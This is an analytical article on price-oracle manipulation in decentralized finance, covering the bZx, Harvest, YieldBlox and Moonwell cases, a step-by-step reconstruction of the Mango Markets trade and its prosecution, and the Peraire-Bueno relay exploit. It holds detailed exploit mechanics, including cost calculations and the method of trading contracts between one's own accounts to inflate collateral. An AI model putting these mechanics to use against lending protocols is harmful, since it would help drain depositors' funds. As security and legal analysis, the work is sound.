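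Both of Kyber's sources for sUSD set prices by formula, and the attacker had moved both. Each still quoted buying and selling prices a small fee apart, so the gap looked normal even though both prices were wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The check on that gap worked as written, which makes the second attack an economic exploit, whereas the first had depended on a code flaw.

The attacker did not need to discover the idea, because samczsun's public article had named bZx and explained the last fix and the assumption behind it. The attacker still had to find a token on bZx's list that broke the assumption, and a large supply of it at a fair price. samczsun's tests assumed that the attacker started with between 150 and 25,000 ETH, but by February 2020 bZx itself offered flash loans of that size, which lasted for one transaction.

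bZx paused its platform again. On the afternoon of the attack, according to The Block's *bZx attacked again, $645K in ETH estimated to be lost*, the team said it was hurrying to add prices from Chainlink, a network whose operators collect prices from outside the blockchain and post them to it. Until then it would allow customers to lend, withdraw and close loans but not open new ones. In March its co-founder Kistner blamed the oracle system for the second attack, and The Block reported plans to combine Chainlink with another price service, Band, and the new version of Uniswap.

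### Later attacks on the same idea

By late 2020 samczsun was writing that attacks on price oracles were increasing. In a later version of their paper, Qin and colleagues put the losses from economic attacks that used flash loans at over $100 million.

The largest early case was the $33 million attack on Harvest in October 2020. Harvest was a vault, a contract that invests its users' deposits and gives them shares in the total, and it valued deposits at the current price in a pool of stablecoins. The attacker traded in the pool to lower the price of USDC, bought into the vault at that price, reversed the trade and cashed out at the normal price. Harvest was not lending to the attacker, so no collateral ratio protected it. In the formula r is 1, and any price error is profitable if it exceeds the cost of causing it. That July, samczsun had reported a similar weakness in a vault at Yearn, another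 investment platform. Yearn's developers did not think they were using a price oracle, because the contract only calculated what its share of a pool would fetch.

Cream, which lost $130 million in October 2021, was a lender, so the condition applied there in its original form. A third lender, Inverse Finance, did average its prices over time. *ACon²* (2022), a paper on combining price sources, attributes Inverse's loss mainly to the short averaging period, and adds that Inverse had accepted a minor token for which Chainlink offered no price.

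### How defenses change the cost

The simplest safety rule is that moving the price must cost more than an attacker can make from it, as *Oracle Manipulation 101* states for Uniswap pools. Most defenses try to raise K or limit what the attacker can borrow.

Qin and colleagues suggested in 2020 that exchanges refuse any single transaction that causes more than 100% slippage. This rule would have stopped the first bZx attack, which caused 200% slippage, but not the second attack three days later. The second attacker's purchase from the Uniswap pool caused only about 62% slippage, and the other purchase caused less. Under the constant-product rule, a trade with 100% slippage still quadruples the quoted price, far more than the price error the attacker needed.

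A time-weighted average price weights each price by how long it lasted. Uniswap's second version, released in 2020, keeps a running total of the price multiplied by time. A lender can read this total twice and divide the difference by the time between readings to get the average. A price that lasts for only part of one transaction doesn't affect the average, because no time passes during a transaction.

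An attacker therefore has to leave the price distorted until the chain adds its next block of transactions. Suppose bZx had averaged the Uniswap price over 150 blocks, or about half an hour. To make the average 2.47 times too high by distorting one block, the attacker would have had to push the price to about 222 times its normal level. This would have taken about 12,200 ETH, which could not have come from a flash loan because a flash loan ends with its transaction. If arbitrageurs had then restored the price before the attacker could trade back, the attacker would have lost about 11,400 ETH by the formula for K, more than the 11,086 ETH that bZx had available to lend. A smaller push would have cost less but would still have lost money.

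However, this cost is proportional to the size of the pool. With 20 ETH in the pool instead of 880, the same price move would cost about 260 ETH. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) credits the formal version of this result to Angeris and Chitra (2020), who set out conditions on liquidity and the cost of moving a price under which manipulation is unprofitable. Uniswap's third version lets liquidity providers limit their tokens to a chosen price range. Outside those ranges the pool may be nearly empty, and *Oracle Manipulation 101* warns that moving the price through such a gap costs almost nothing.

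The calculation also assumes that arbitrageurs trade before the manipulator can reverse the trade. Someone who can decide the order of transactions in the next block can reverse it first, and then the cost falls back toward the fees. samczsun raised this possibility in 2020, and *ACon²* cites research on manipulators who work with miners, the operators who ordered Ethereum's transactions at the time.

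A longer period makes an average harder to manipulate but slower to follow the market. *Ormer* (2024), which proposes a replacement for simple averages, describes this trade-off. The lag can cost a lender money even without manipulation. If a token loses 40% of its value at once and the oracle still reports the old price, m/p is 1.67. A borrower can then profit from a ratio of 1.5 with K at zero. Limits on how far a reported price may move have the same weakness, as *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) points out.

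The use of average prices is still spreading. In August 2026 the prediction market Polymarket began settling its short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices by an average, usually over the last 60 seconds, instead of a single price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that pushing the market during the last ten seconds now moves the result only a sixth as far.

An outside price feed that combines many exchanges forces an attacker to move the whole market. Chainlink, which sells such feeds, argues in *market manipulation vs oracle exploits* that it costs less to move the price on one exchange than on all of them. It also concedes that a feed can work properly and still report the price of a manipulated market. In the Mango Markets case of October 2022, the trader raised a lender's price for a token by buying it on the exchanges that the oracle used.

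A price feed from outside the blockchain may also depend on prices on it without its users noticing. In December 2019 someone traded repeatedly on Synthetix while moving the price of the token MKR in a Uniswap pool. Synthetix got its prices from outside the blockchain, but samczsun thinks its source took the MKR price from that pool, which was too small for arbitrageurs to correct the price quickly.

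Price feeds add new parties that must be trusted. Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an attacker opened and closed trades at prices of their own choosing on Ostium, an exchange for perpetual futures (bets on a price with no expiry date), apparently after stealing the key that signs the exchange's prices. Estimates of the loss run from $18 million to over $23 million. Mistakes in setting up a feed are just as damaging, because the attacker doesn't have to spend money to create a false price. Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks* reports that the lender Ploutos Money valued USDC at the price of bitcoin in February 2026. One block after the change took effect, someone borrowed 187 ETH against eight dollars' worth of collateral. Exploiting such a mistake requires watching for it, but no knowledge of how markets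 respond to trades.

In 2020, samczsun's first advice to lenders was to check whether a token trades enough to be accepted as collateral. *SC03:2026* (2026), the entry on price oracles in a list of common weaknesses from the security foundation OWASP, also recommends fixed limits on borrowing. A limit on the total that anyone can borrow against a token works even if the oracle fails, because it caps cm/r directly. If the cap is lower than the cost of moving the price, the attack cannot make a profit. Lenders lose business, however, because the tokens that most need a low limit are the ones whose owners have few other places to borrow.

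A delay of even one block between depositing collateral and borrowing against it would prevent the February trade, because the attacker would have to repay the flash loan before they could borrow. But it would also stop honest users from doing both steps in one transaction, and it would not stop an attacker who used their own capital.

### Whether it still pays

According to OWASP's list, very large thefts that relied on oracle manipulation alone were less common in 2025, and manipulated prices were more often one part of a longer attack. The 2026 cases show that oracle manipulation alone still works against lenders that accept thinly traded tokens.

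On 22 February 2026 an attacker took more than $10 million from YieldBlox, a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain. According to QuillAudits' *How a Single Trade Caused YieldBlox $10M Loss*, the code had no bug. The pool accepted a token called USTRY, which normally traded at about a dollar but was hardly being traded at the time. One purchase raised its price to $106. YieldBlox averaged prices weighted by trading volume, which protects a busy market because one odd trade is a tiny share of the total. With so little other trading, the purchase made up nearly the whole average. No ordinary collateral ratio would have helped, because the price was wrong by about a hundredfold and the manipulation cost almost nothing.

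The lender Moonwell lost about $8.7 million in August 2026 after someone inflated the price of MAMO, an illiquid token, borrowed other assets against it and abandoned the collateral. An earlier oracle manipulation, in November 2025, cost Moonwell $3.7 million (Molly White, 2026, *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year*). Quantstamp counted eleven oracle and price-manipulation incidents in August 2026, with losses of $135.87 million.

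Much of that money did not stay with the attackers. The same month, an attacker drove up the price of TONIC, the thinly traded token of the lender Tectonic, and borrowed more than $75 million against it. Tectonic runs on Cronos, a blockchain operated by a small group with close ties to the exchange Crypto.com. The operators halted the chain for almost 24 hours and restored its ledger to a point before the attack. White reports in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that the attacker had by then moved only about $6 million to Ethereum, where the Cronos operators could not reverse the transfers.

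## The Mango Markets trade, 11 October 2022

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on Solana, a blockchain separate from Ethereum. On the evening of 11 October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg, an American trader working from Puerto Rico, pushed up the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, for about 20 minutes and borrowed nearly everything the platform could lend. Unlike the bZx attacks, which each fitted into one transaction and relied on a flash loan, Eisenberg's trade took about half an hour, ran across several markets and started with 10 million USDC.

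US authorities later sued and prosecuted Eisenberg, so the record is unusually detailed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gave its version of events in its *Complaint* (2023). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, gave its version in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023). The trial judge, Arun Subramanian, also described the events in a May 2025 opinion. The complaints are accusations, but the defense mostly disputed whether the trade was illegal. Eisenberg's lawyer Brian Klein told the jury that it was a "successful, legal trading strategy", according to Blockworks' *Crypto trader convicted in $110M Mango Markets fraud trial*.

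### Perpetual futures

An ordinary future commits two people to trade at a set price on a set day, and the contract's price has to converge on the market price as that day approaches. A perpetual future is a bet on the price with no set end date. The platform updates each side's gains and losses continuously, and usually keeps the contract's price close to the market price with small regular payments between them.

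Every contract has a long side, which gains when the price rises, and a short side, which gains when it falls. Suppose one trader goes long on 100 tokens at $1 and another takes the short side of the same contract. If the price rises to $1.50, the long side gains $50 and the short side loses $50. Neither trader needs to own any tokens.

Both traders post a deposit, which can be much smaller than the $100 the contract covers. If each has posted $25, the short side's deposit is gone once the price reaches $1.25. The platform's liquidators are supposed to close the position before then. If they are too slow and the price reaches $1.50, the long side has gained $50 on paper, but the short side has only $25 to pay. Someone else must supply the other $25, or the long side is not paid in full. Mango had an insurance fund for such cases, which came from selling 500 million MNGO to the public in August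 2021 for over $70 million.

Mango also let customers borrow, up to a limit based on the value of their whole portfolio, including open contracts at their current price. So an unrealized gain, one the customer had not yet cashed in, served as collateral for a loan in bitcoin, ether or dollars.

The rule is sensible because a trader who is $50 ahead could normally close the contract and take the cash. But it works only if people would trade in quantity at the price used and the losing side can pay, and neither was true in Eisenberg's trade.

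### The trade, step by step

Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts on Mango. The SEC and the CFTC both state that he put about 5 million USDC in each, so his total deposit was about 10 million USDC.

At about 6:24 pm Eastern time, one of Eisenberg's accounts sold the other perpetual futures on 488,302,109 MNGO at 0.0382 USDC each. The contracts covered tokens worth 18.65 million USDC, about 3.7 times the deposit behind each side. That was nearly as many MNGO as were in circulation, which the SEC puts at about 500 million. It would have been hard to find someone else to take the other side without moving the price, and the CFTC says Eisenberg took the short side himself to make sure the long side had a counterparty.

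He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges from which Mango's oracle took its MNGO price: FTX and AscendEX, which were run by companies, and Serum, which ran as a program on Solana. As he bought, the price of the contracts on Mango rose from 0.0382 to a high of about 0.54 USDC, and he borrowed against the long account. The times of the first position and of the first and last withdrawals come from the judge's opinion, and the rest comes from the two complaints.

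| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:24 pm | Eisenberg's two accounts trade the contracts with each other |
| 6:26:59 pm | First purchase on the exchange whose orders the SEC lists |
| 6:28:06 pm | A purchase on the same exchange at $0.455 |
| 6:29 pm | First withdrawal from Mango |
| About 6:45 pm | MNGO reaches $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91 on the three exchanges |
| 6:47:14 pm | Eisenberg offers 795,771 MNGO for sale at $0.05 |
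| 6:57 pm | Last withdrawal from Mango |

Eisenberg made 19 withdrawals, in USDC, bitcoin, ether and other assets. The SEC values them at about $116 million and the CFTC at $114 million. The Justice Department's *Man Convicted For $110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme*, an April 2024 press release, uses a rounder figure. By the SEC's count, Mango's users had about $104 million on the platform at the time, less than Eisenberg withdrew. The SEC does not explain the difference in its complaint, but his own 10 million USDC would account for most of it if the count leaves that money out.

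After Eisenberg stopped buying, MNGO fell to $0.031 and then as low as $0.0198, about half its price that afternoon. According to the judge's opinion, he also sold MNGO and then borrowed against the short account, which gained as the price fell. Both regulators attribute all the borrowing to the long account. The short account could have supported only a small part of the borrowing, because the account was worth less than 14 million USDC even with MNGO at $0.02.

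### The collateral sum

The long account was worth its deposit plus the gain on the contracts. If m is the price of MNGO on Mango, then in millions of USDC:

long account = 5 + 488.3 × (m − 0.0382)

The short account was worth 5 minus the same gain. The table leaves out the loans, so it shows both accounts as Mango would have valued them before any withdrawal.

| Price of MNGO (USDC) | Long account (millions) | Short account (millions) | Both together (millions) |
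|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0382 (start) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.0484 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.27 | 118.2 | −108.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.54 (peak) | 250.0 | −240.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 (afterwards) | −3.9 | 13.9 | 10.0 |

The last column stays at 10 million USDC at any price because one account's gain was the other's loss. Mango valued the two accounts separately. At the peak, it counted the long account's gain of 245 million as collateral, although Eisenberg himself owed that money through the short account, where he had posted 5 million and had no reason to add more.

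The long account's value passed 116 million USDC when MNGO reached about $0.27, seven times its starting price. That was the lowest price at which the account could have supported all the loans, assuming Mango lent the full value of the collateral. At the peak, the account was worth more than twice the loans, so even a collateral ratio of 200% would have allowed them. Eisenberg couldn't borrow more because Mango had almost nothing left to lend.

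The contracts increased the value of Eisenberg's collateral much more than MNGO tokens would have. In the second bZx attack, the value of the collateral rose in proportion to the price. Here the price rose 14-fold and the long account's value rose 50-fold, because the contracts covered 3.7 times the deposit and all of the gain went to the account. Tokens would also have been hard to buy. At the starting price of $0.0382, 5 million USDC would have paid for 131 million MNGO, a quarter of the circulating supply, and buying that many would have driven the price far higher. By trading contracts with himself, Eisenberg took on a much larger position without moving the market price.

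Eisenberg borrowed about $116 million and abandoned deposits of $10 million. By the profit condition from the second bZx attack, he made about $106 million, minus whatever he lost on the MNGO he bought. He later returned part of the money.

### What it cost to move the price

The SEC says that Eisenberg bought over 4.5 million MNGO in about 20 minutes, 3.5 million of them on one platform. He held contracts on more than a hundred times as many tokens. His purchases raised the oracle's price, and each one-cent rise added about $4.9 million to the long account.

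The SEC's complaint lists his orders on one exchange, where MNGO traded through an order book, a list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. A large buyer uses up the cheapest offers first and then has to pay more. His first two purchases, about 30,000 tokens each, cost roughly $0.04 per token. Half a minute later he bought 197,560 tokens at an average of $0.118. At 6:28:06 pm, 67 seconds after the first purchase, he bought 25 tokens for about $11 in total, or $0.455 each, more than eleven times the price he paid in the first purchase.

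He bought a total of 1,053,287 MNGO on this exchange. The listed orders add up to about $74,500, or seven cents a token. A single order with a limit price of $0.05 bought nearly three quarters of the tokens. The CFTC, evidently describing the same exchange, puts the cost at over $75,000 and says about 120,000 MNGO traded there in an average hour.

Neither regulator gives the cost on the other exchanges. The highest price anywhere was $0.91, so 4.5 million tokens cannot have cost more than about $4.1 million. He probably paid much less, because most of the purchases with known prices were made far below the peak. He also recovered some of the money when he sold the tokens.

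Accounts of the trade give different price rises because they measure different things. The SEC's figure of more than 2,200% matches the rise from $0.0382 to $0.91 on the exchange with the highest price, and its 1,300% figure is the rise in the price of the contracts on Mango. A prosecutor told the jury that the price rose 1,000% in 20 minutes, according to Inner City Press, a news site that covered the trial.

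The oracle's method helped him. According to the CFTC, it averaged the prices on the three exchanges. At about 6:45 pm those prices were $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91, which average $0.50, close to the $0.54 that the contracts reached. The middle price, $0.45, would still have supported all the loans. If Mango had valued a customer's gains at the lowest of the three, the long account would have been worth about 50 million USDC, less than half of what he took. To inflate gains under that rule, a trader has to raise the price on every exchange, including the one with the most offers to sell.

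### Half an hour in which others could react

Eisenberg could not have funded this trade with a flash loan. FTX and AscendEX kept their customers' trades in their own records, off the blockchain, so no atomic transaction could include a purchase there. He had to raise the price with money he already held and keep it high while he borrowed, and for about half an hour anyone watching could have traded against him.

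MNGO holders had the clearest reason to do so. On the exchange with the listed orders, Eisenberg offered at 6:35:36 pm to buy 23,223 MNGO at $0.455, or more than $10,500 for tokens that had been worth about $890 ten minutes earlier. Sellers took until 6:45:23 pm to fill the order. If holders had brought 10 million tokens to that exchange, 2% of the supply in circulation, he would have had to spend another $4.6 million or let the price fall. But an exchange's customers can sell only what they have deposited there, and people who kept their MNGO elsewhere would have had to notice the price and then move their tokens.

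Liquidators were the next defense. The short account had lost its whole deposit by the time MNGO reached $0.0484, a rise of only 27%. But a liquidator who took over the position would have been short almost the entire circulating supply of a token whose price was still climbing, and buying MNGO to close the short would have driven the price up further.

Mango's staff could also have stopped the trade. A seven-member Upgrade Council, which included the platform's creators, could change the program by majority vote without asking the token's other holders. The council voted on 12 October to halt the platform, after the money had left.

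Eisenberg's potential loss depended on how others reacted. Changes in the price of MNGO alone posed little danger to him, because one of his accounts gained what the other lost. If holders had sold enough MNGO to keep the price down, he would have lost some of what he had spent on tokens. He would have lost more if liquidators had closed the short account near the top and the price had then collapsed before he borrowed, since he would have lost both the deposit in the short account and the gain on the long account. A freeze on withdrawals could have trapped both deposits. At worst, he would therefore have lost 10 million USDC plus the cost of the MNGO, perhaps $14 million at most, compared with the $132 in fees that the first bZx attack cost.

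### A platform that worked as designed

Neither regulator alleges that any part of Mango's software failed, whereas the first bZx attack depended on a check that did not run. The oracle reported the prices of actual trades, and the platform valued the contracts at those prices and lent up to the limit that its rules allowed. Four days after the trade, Eisenberg wrote on Twitter, in a statement the SEC quotes, that he had been part of a team "using the protocol as designed". He added that the developers might not have foreseen all the consequences of their settings.

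The trade counts as an economic exploit, even in the narrow sense that Werner and colleagues prefer, because it took time and put Eisenberg's own money at risk. He manipulated the market that the oracle measured, not the oracle itself, although the CFTC calls the trade "oracle manipulation".

The trade depended on two of Mango's risk settings. Mango let one account hold contracts on nearly all the MNGO in circulation, worth about $19 million at the starting price, while its users had $104 million on the platform. It also let traders use unrealized gains on MNGO as collateral for loans in any other asset. If only deposits had counted as collateral, the two accounts could have borrowed no more than the 10 million USDC they started with. That rule would inconvenience honest traders, who would have to close a winning position before they could use the gain. A limit on contract size proportional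 to normal daily trading volume would have inconvenienced them less, since few people would want to hold a position on the whole supply of a small token.

Eisenberg had to know these settings, as well as which three exchanges fed the oracle and how few offers to sell MNGO each had. The trade seems to have needed less programming than either bZx attack. Mango had a public website, and the listed orders came 5 to 30 seconds apart at first and then minutes apart, slow enough for a person to place by hand. Eisenberg mentioned a team, so it is unclear who did what.

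### Accounts under other names

Every step of the bZx attacks took place on the blockchain, where users don't have to give a name. Eisenberg, however, needed accounts on exchanges run by companies, and at least one seems to have asked him to identify himself. The CFTC alleges that he used a false name and false identification to open an account on one exchange, and that on another he gave no name and disguised his location. According to Inner City Press, prosecutor Tian Huang told the jury in her opening statement that he had pretended to be a Ukrainian woman.

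Mango did not require identification. Blockworks reported that Klein told the jury in Eisenberg's defense that nobody had required him to prove his identity, keep up his collateral or pass a credit check. The CFTC considered the anonymity part of the deception, because it hid from Mango that one person was on both sides of the contracts. If Mango had known who its customers were, it could have added the two accounts together and found that their combined value was 10 million USDC at any price.

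Economic knowledge alone was not enough to make this trade. Eisenberg did not need a bank job, a broker or a trading license. The exchange accounts he used appear to have been ordinary customer accounts, and neither complaint indicates that he needed a professional's privileges to buy a few million tokens. But he did need millions of dollars, and either a way past the exchanges' identity checks or a willingness to use his own name. An outsider who understood the economics equally well but had only a few thousand dollars could not have made the trade.

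## What happened to Eisenberg and the money

After the trade, Mango's depositors could not withdraw their money. Eisenberg began to negotiate almost immediately, from an account that did not carry his name. Mango was run as a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, in which holders of its MNGO token, rather than a board of directors, decided how to spend its treasury by online vote, with one vote per token.

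### The settlement

Eisenberg first offered to send back some of the tokens he had borrowed if the DAO used its treasury of about $70 million to repay depositors. Token holders would also have to give up their claims against him and agree not to pursue a criminal investigation or freeze his funds. He voted for this proposal with roughly 33 million MNGO he had just withdrawn from Mango. Few others supported it, and it failed.

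Mango's team put a different deal to the vote on 14 October 2022, and it passed the next day with more than 90% of the votes cast. Eisenberg would return assets worth up to $67 million and keep about $47 million, which the proposal treated as a bug bounty, a reward that a software project pays to someone who reports a flaw instead of exploiting it. Projects usually set the amount in advance, but Eisenberg already had the money and Mango was asking for some of it back. The deal still included the promise not to seek a criminal investigation.

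Eisenberg returned $67 million of the roughly $114 million he had withdrawn and kept $47 million. He had left about $10 million of his own deposits behind, so he gained around $37 million, less whatever he lost on the MNGO he bought. Depositors had $104 million on the platform, and Mango's treasury covered the roughly $37 million he did not return to them, so the token holders bore that loss through the treasury.

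On 15 October, the day the vote closed, Eisenberg wrote publicly under his own name that he believed the trade had been legal. He compared the settlement to auto-deleveraging, a procedure in which an exchange takes back some of the winning traders' profits when the losing side cannot pay. This comparison weakens his case because the trader who could not pay was Eisenberg himself, through his other account. An exchange that canceled the winning contracts against the losing ones would have left him with no gain.

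The settlement did not protect Eisenberg for long. Token holders could promise not to call the police, but prosecutors could still bring a case. In January 2023 Mango Labs, a company behind the platform, sued him for the $47 million and argued that the DAO had agreed to the deal only under duress.

### Arrest and verdict

Federal agents arrested Eisenberg in Puerto Rico on 26 December 2022, eleven weeks after the trade. An indictment on 9 January 2023 charged him with commodities fraud (deception in connection with trading commodities or contracts based on them), commodities manipulation (artificially moving their price) and wire fraud (using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by false statements).

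The manipulation charge matched the trade most closely. The Department of Justice called the prosecution its first open-market manipulation case in cryptocurrency. In April 2024, after a ten-day trial in Manhattan, the jury found Eisenberg guilty on all three charges.

Eisenberg was also in custody over child sexual abuse material that investigators found in his possession after the arrest. He pleaded guilty to that charge in 2024. On 1 May 2025 Judge Subramanian sentenced him to 52 months in prison for it (*Mango Markets Exploiter Gets 4+ Years for Child Porn; Fraud Retrial Looms*, 2025). By then the judge was considering a new trial on the Mango charges.

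### The wrong court

The US Constitution requires prosecutors to try a crime where the defendant committed it. Eisenberg had worked from Puerto Rico, and his lawyers argued in a motion that the case did not belong in Manhattan. Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* quotes their claim that "not a single act" connected with the crimes took place in the district.

Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to New York that prosecutors had. AscendEX, one of the exchanges where Eisenberg bought MNGO, used a vendor called HD Consulting, and some of the vendor's Manhattan staff had helped identify the manipulation. An investor in Poughkeepsie, which is in the same court district, had also tried and failed to withdraw MNGO from Mango while the price was manipulated.

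On 23 May 2025 the judge vacated the convictions for commodities fraud and manipulation, ruling that neither link showed that an essential part of those offenses took place in the district. The vendor's staff had noticed the manipulation but had not taken part in it. The investor was affected by it, but Eisenberg had done nothing in Poughkeepsie.

The judge did not acquit Eisenberg of those two charges or find that the trading was lawful. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that prosecutors who choose the wrong court may try the defendant again in the right one. The Justice Department then had to decide whether to retry Eisenberg, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). Only the jury has decided whether he unlawfully manipulated the price of MNGO, and its verdict no longer has legal force.

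A later Supreme Court decision makes it harder to argue that the judge was wrong about venue. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, had given federal agents a false invoice at his home in Seattle, and prosecutors tried him in San Francisco, where the investigation was based. In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the Court held that venue depends on where the charged conduct occurred, not where its effects were felt, according to Anello and Albert (2026), in *Has SCOTUS Scrapped Local Feds' Expansive View of Venue?* The Poughkeepsie argument relied on effects. But Anello and Albert expect the existing venue rules for wire fraud to survive, so the decision probably has little bearing on the wire fraud charge, which prosecutors are still fighting over.

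### No false statement to Mango

On the wire fraud charge, however, the judge acquitted Eisenberg because prosecutors had not proved that he told Mango anything false. He did so under Rule 29 of the federal criminal rules, which lets a judge overturn a guilty verdict if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence.

Prosecutors had argued that Eisenberg, by pressing a button marked "borrow", falsely stated that he intended to repay and that his collateral was valuable. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes how the judge answered each claim.

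The judge found no evidence that Mango required borrowers to promise to repay. It had no terms of service, and no trial evidence showed that its borrowing function created a duty to repay, even though people usually understand borrowing that way. He wrote that the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral". Without a promise to repay, secretly planning not to repay could not be a lie.

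The absence of terms mattered because, under fraud law, a borrower who signs a loan agreement while planning never to repay has made a false statement about their intentions. Taking a non-recourse loan, where the lender can claim only the collateral, involves no such statement. In the judge's view of the evidence, Mango had offered a non-recourse loan.

The judge agreed with Eisenberg that the platform automatically measured the value of his collateral. Eisenberg did not fill in a form saying what his contracts were worth.

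The CFTC says Eisenberg gave one exchange a false name, but this did not help prosecutors with the wire fraud verdict, which depended on what he had represented to Mango.

WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains why prosecutors run into this problem. Open-market manipulation consists only of trades, so there is no statement to call fraudulent. Prosecutors charging it as fraud often argue instead that the trades implied something false, or that one trader owed another a duty of confidence. WilmerHale discusses the Eisenberg ruling alongside two other recent decisions that show the limits of this approach.

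The two rulings together were therefore awkward for the government. The law against manipulation covers false prices directly, but prosecutors had brought the manipulation charges in the wrong court. The remaining charge, wire fraud, requires a false statement.

### Whether a program can be deceived

The defense case rests on the claim that Eisenberg did only what the program allowed. Some people in cryptocurrency go further and say that "code is law", meaning that any transaction a program accepts is permitted. The judge's ruling did not depend on that theory. He looked for a promise or a false statement, as a court would in a dispute over a paper contract, and did not find one. Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025), in *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, also argue that the ruling does not endorse the theory, although their title is mistaken because the trial judge,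 not an appeals court, overturned the verdict. A platform with written terms that required repayment and banned manipulation would have given prosecutors a much stronger case.

The Justice Department appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025 and quoted by DL News, prosecutors made three main arguments.

- The word "borrow" itself conveys an intent to repay, and Mango's user guide explained what borrowing involved. Borrowers had to pay interest and keep their "Health Ratio", a measure of how well their assets covered their debts, above zero until they had repaid the loan.
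- Fraud does not require a written contract or a formal negotiation. Courts regularly uphold convictions of people who lied to investors without putting anything in writing.
- Mango's program was ordinary software, like the programs that banks use to approve loans. People controlled it and could change or pause it, as they did in response to Eisenberg's trade.

The user guide is the strongest of these points because it counters the judge's finding that borrowing on Mango created no obligation. But the rule about the Health Ratio can also be read as a description of what the program does. If a borrower's ratio falls below zero, liquidators may take the collateral. On that reading, the borrower can either keep the account healthy or lose what is in it, and has promised nothing more. The appeals court would have to decide which reading a reasonable jury could accept. On an appeal of this kind,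 it must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution.

Someone who types a false income into an online loan application has plainly committed fraud, even if no bank employee ever reads it, because the bank's program relies on a statement the applicant knows to be false. Lying to a program can therefore be fraud, and the judge's ruling does not say otherwise. Eisenberg's case is harder for prosecutors because he typed in nothing false. He made real purchases at real prices, and Mango's program used those prices to calculate how much he could borrow.

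Prosecutors can reply that he made those purchases only to mislead the program. Nobody who wanted to own MNGO would have paid $0.455 for a token that had cost $0.04 a minute earlier. A seller who paints over rust to fool an inspector has also said nothing, yet courts can treat such concealment as fraud. Whether a trade can mislead in the same way is a hard question because every large purchase moves the price, and most large buyers are not trying to deceive anyone. Manipulation law deals with this by making liability depend on the trader's intent. If wire fraud covered every trade that sent a misleading signal, it would apply to much of the same conduct without the same limits.

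The Second Circuit does not appear to have ruled by late November 2026. Another judge in the same district relied on the Eisenberg decision that month, and the law firm Steptoe was still citing it as good law. If the appeals court sides with prosecutors, it can restore the jury's wire fraud verdict without a new trial.

The civil suits by the SEC and the CFTC appear to have been on hold during the criminal case, and neither seems to have produced a judgment. Eisenberg's acquittal does not end them, because a civil regulator has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and both agencies allege manipulation as well as deception. The SEC must also prove that MNGO was a security, which is disputed for many tokens. In September 2024, Mango's DAO and related companies avoided that dispute by settling SEC claims about unregistered sales of MNGO, agreeing to pay nearly $700,000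 and destroy their tokens. Mango Markets announced in January 2025 that it was winding down.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

The ruling that relied on Eisenberg came in the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In April 2023 they used a more technical trade than Eisenberg's to take about $25 million from automated traders on Ethereum in 12 seconds. Prosecutors charged them in May 2024 with wire fraud and related conspiracies.

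They targeted bots that carry out sandwich attacks. Transactions on Ethereum wait in a public queue before they take effect. When a sandwich bot detects a large pending purchase, it buys the same token first, waits for that purchase to push the price up, and then sells. The bot profits from the price impact, and the other buyer gets a worse price.

The bots were vulnerable because of how Ethereum adds transactions to its ledger. Operators called validators take turns publishing blocks of transactions. Most use software called MEV-Boost, in which an intermediary called a relay keeps a block's contents secret until the validator has signed a commitment to publish it. Otherwise the validator could see the bots' planned trades and trade against them.

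CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024) reports that the brothers set up 16 validators. BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* reports that when one of these validators was due to publish a block, the brothers placed eight purchases in the public queue as bait, and several bots prepared to buy ahead of them. The brothers then sent the relay a commitment with a deliberately faulty signature. The relay did not check it properly and revealed the block. The Ethereum network rejected the block because of the faulty signature, which gave the brothers time to publish one of their own.

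In the new block, the brothers kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own bait with large sales. The bots pushed the price up, the brothers sold to them at the peak, and the bots were left with nearly worthless tokens. Ethereum penalized the validator 1 ETH, then about $1,800, for signing two blocks, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*. The relay's failure to check the signature was a code flaw, but the profit came from the price impact the bots were trying to exploit.

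A trial of nearly four weeks ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, finding that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing its recipient. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), she reasoned that the bait transactions had not promised the bots anything and did take effect on the blockchain less than a minute later. Prosecutors also had not shown that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block, since it could equally have been a commitment either to publish the block or to pay the penalty.

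That is close to reading Mango's loans as letting a borrower either repay or lose the collateral. In both cases the judge asked whether the system's rules amounted to a promise or only set a price for breaking them, and prosecutors had no document that settled the question.

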